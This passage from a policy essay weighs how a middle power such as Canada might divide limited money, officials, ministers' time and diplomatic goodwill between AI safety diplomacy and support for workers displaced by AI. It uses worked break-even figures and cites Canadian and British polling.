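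By Tessari L'Allié's figures, Canada's 2024 budget put 2.4 billion Canadian dollars into AI, mostly for computing power and faster adoption. About 100 million of that, or 4 per cent, was for displaced workers and a new AI safety institute together. Supporters of either would have done better to seek more money from the remaining 96 per cent than from each other's share.

Ministers' time is scarcer. A prime minister who chairs an AI task force and hosts a summit has less time for a benefit reform that may upset employers, unions and provinces. The reform is easier to delegate, because a labour minister can run it with the prime minister's occasional support, while other leaders expect to negotiate with someone of their own rank.

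Governments also have few officials who understand frontier AI well. An official who can judge whether a new model is dangerous may also be the best person to tell the labour ministry which jobs it could do. Instead of having ministries compete for such people, a government could set up a small central team to test new models and share the results across ministries. The team would be busiest, however, when an incident and a wave of layoffs happened at the same time.

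Goodwill in Washington may be the scarcest resource these countries have. A country might need it for access to models, cooperation on safety and tolerance of a digital tax, and may not have enough for all three. The June order also shows how uncertain the benefits of goodwill are. Leicht believes that American officials did not seriously consider the order's effect on allies. If he is right, years of friendly relations did not help them. He thinks allies could get exemptions fairly easily if someone involved in the decision had a reason to ask. This would favour using goodwill for a few specific requests, agreed before the next emergency.

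### A break-even for diplomacy

Suppose that a country of 40 million people has 100 million dollars to spend. Wage insurance would return 120 million in higher earnings and lower benefit payments. A catastrophe would cost the country 30 trillion, or 750,000 dollars per person. Diplomacy at the same price does as well as wage insurance if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by

120 million / 30 trillion = 0.000004,

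or 4 in a million. That looks like a very low bar. If a working agreement would reduce the probability by one percentage point, the country needs only a 1 in 2,500 chance that its own effort brings the agreement about.

This calculation does not settle the question, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk. Serious people disagree about whether the risk itself is nearer 10 per cent or a tiny fraction of 1 per cent, and no experiment could distinguish a reduction of 4 in a million from one of 4 in a billion. Supporters and sceptics of diplomacy can therefore always choose a number on their preferred side of the threshold. The same reasoning would also justify almost any project said to make a vast disaster very slightly less likely.

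Diplomacy can also do harm. Suppose the effort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a good agreement that lowers the risk by one percentage point. That lowers the expected risk by 10 in a million. But suppose it also has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a weak agreement that blocks better rules and raises the risk by half a percentage point. That raises the expected risk by the same amount, so the expected benefit is zero. A small error in either guess could change whether the money is expected to do good or harm.

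One country's work may also change nothing. If the United States and China have both decided against an agreement, another Canadian summit will not produce one, and if both want it, they may not need Canada. A middle power matters in the cases in between, for example by offering a neutral place to meet or an inspection method that both sides trust. Its chance of making a difference could be well above 1 in 2,500 in a good year and close to zero in a bad one, so it has reason to prepare proposals cheaply and spend more when the two governments show interest.

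The example also assumes that the government must choose between wage insurance and diplomacy, a choice governments rarely face. If wage insurance returns 120 million on 100 million within a few years, the government can borrow to pay for it and still fund the diplomacy.

### Which to do first

The case for putting safety first rests on the threat of extinction, so it is strongest for the few dangers that nobody could reverse. Many AI accidents would be recoverable, and workers also suffer lasting harm when help comes late, as happened in towns exposed to Chinese imports. The threat of extinction is therefore little reason to neglect workers for the sake of, say, common reporting forms.

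Davidson expects a middle power's leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and Leicht advises negotiating early. Benefits can wait a little longer if the payment system works and parliament has already passed a law that increases them when displacement rises. With this groundwork done, a government can give more attention to negotiations without leaving its workers unprotected.

An agreement that slowed frontier AI could also help workers. Suppose a country with 20 million workers would lose 2 million jobs to AI over five years, or 400,000 a year, and its employers and training schemes can place 250,000 displaced people a year. After five years, 750,000 of them would still be waiting to be placed. If a slowdown spread the same losses over ten years, the country would lose 200,000 jobs a year and could place everyone who lost one.

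However, a limit on new models does not stop employers from using existing ones, so it helps less the more job losses those models can cause. If existing models would cause half of those losses at the old pace, the country would lose 300,000 jobs a year for the first five years. The backlog would reach 250,000, still a third of what it would have been.

A worldwide slowdown should also be better for workers than a national one. Leicht warns that a country that delays AI on its own leaves its workers less experienced with it and easier to replace later. If developers everywhere slowed down, that country's competitors would be waiting for better models too.

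### Whether fear for jobs helps the case for safety rules

In the Angus Reid Institute poll, 68 per cent of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI companies heavily even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 45 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs significantly within about ten years, and only 3 per cent expected a significant increase. The pollsters did not ask about treaties or make people choose between safety and help for workers, so the results cannot show which they would put first.

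Its figures by party do suggest that policies on job loss appeal to some voters who do not want heavy regulation. Among past Conservative voters, 52 per cent wanted heavy regulation, but 72 per cent agreed that companies which replace employees with AI should pay more tax. Among Liberal voters, the figures were 84 and 86 per cent. A party that offered both policies might therefore win wider support than one that spoke only about dangerous models.

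But people who fear for their jobs may support measures that do nothing for safety. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of British adults see AI as more of a risk to society and 16 per cent as more of an opportunity. The institute criticises governments for answering these worries with blunt measures such as bans on new data centres, and calls for a proper programme to help workers through the transition. It wants countries to adopt AI quickly, so it has its own reasons to dislike bans. Still, a local ban mostly moves the data centre elsewhere, where developers can use it to train the same model, which can displace the same workers.

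Public distrust may also weaken support for any ambitious plan. In the Canadian poll, 74 per cent of respondents thought no government could regulate AI fast enough to keep up. Some may want stronger institutions, while others may see no point in trying. A small but visible success, such as paying benefits on time after a layoff, might do more to change their minds than another declaration.

Support also varies between countries. The Tony Blair Institute cites surveys in which 76 per cent of people in India and 79 per cent in Nigeria trust AI. Fear of job loss could help a Canadian government win public support for a treaty, but it will not do the same in countries where most people expect AI to make them better off. Diplomats would probably get further there by offering access to models and computing power in exchange for safety commitments.
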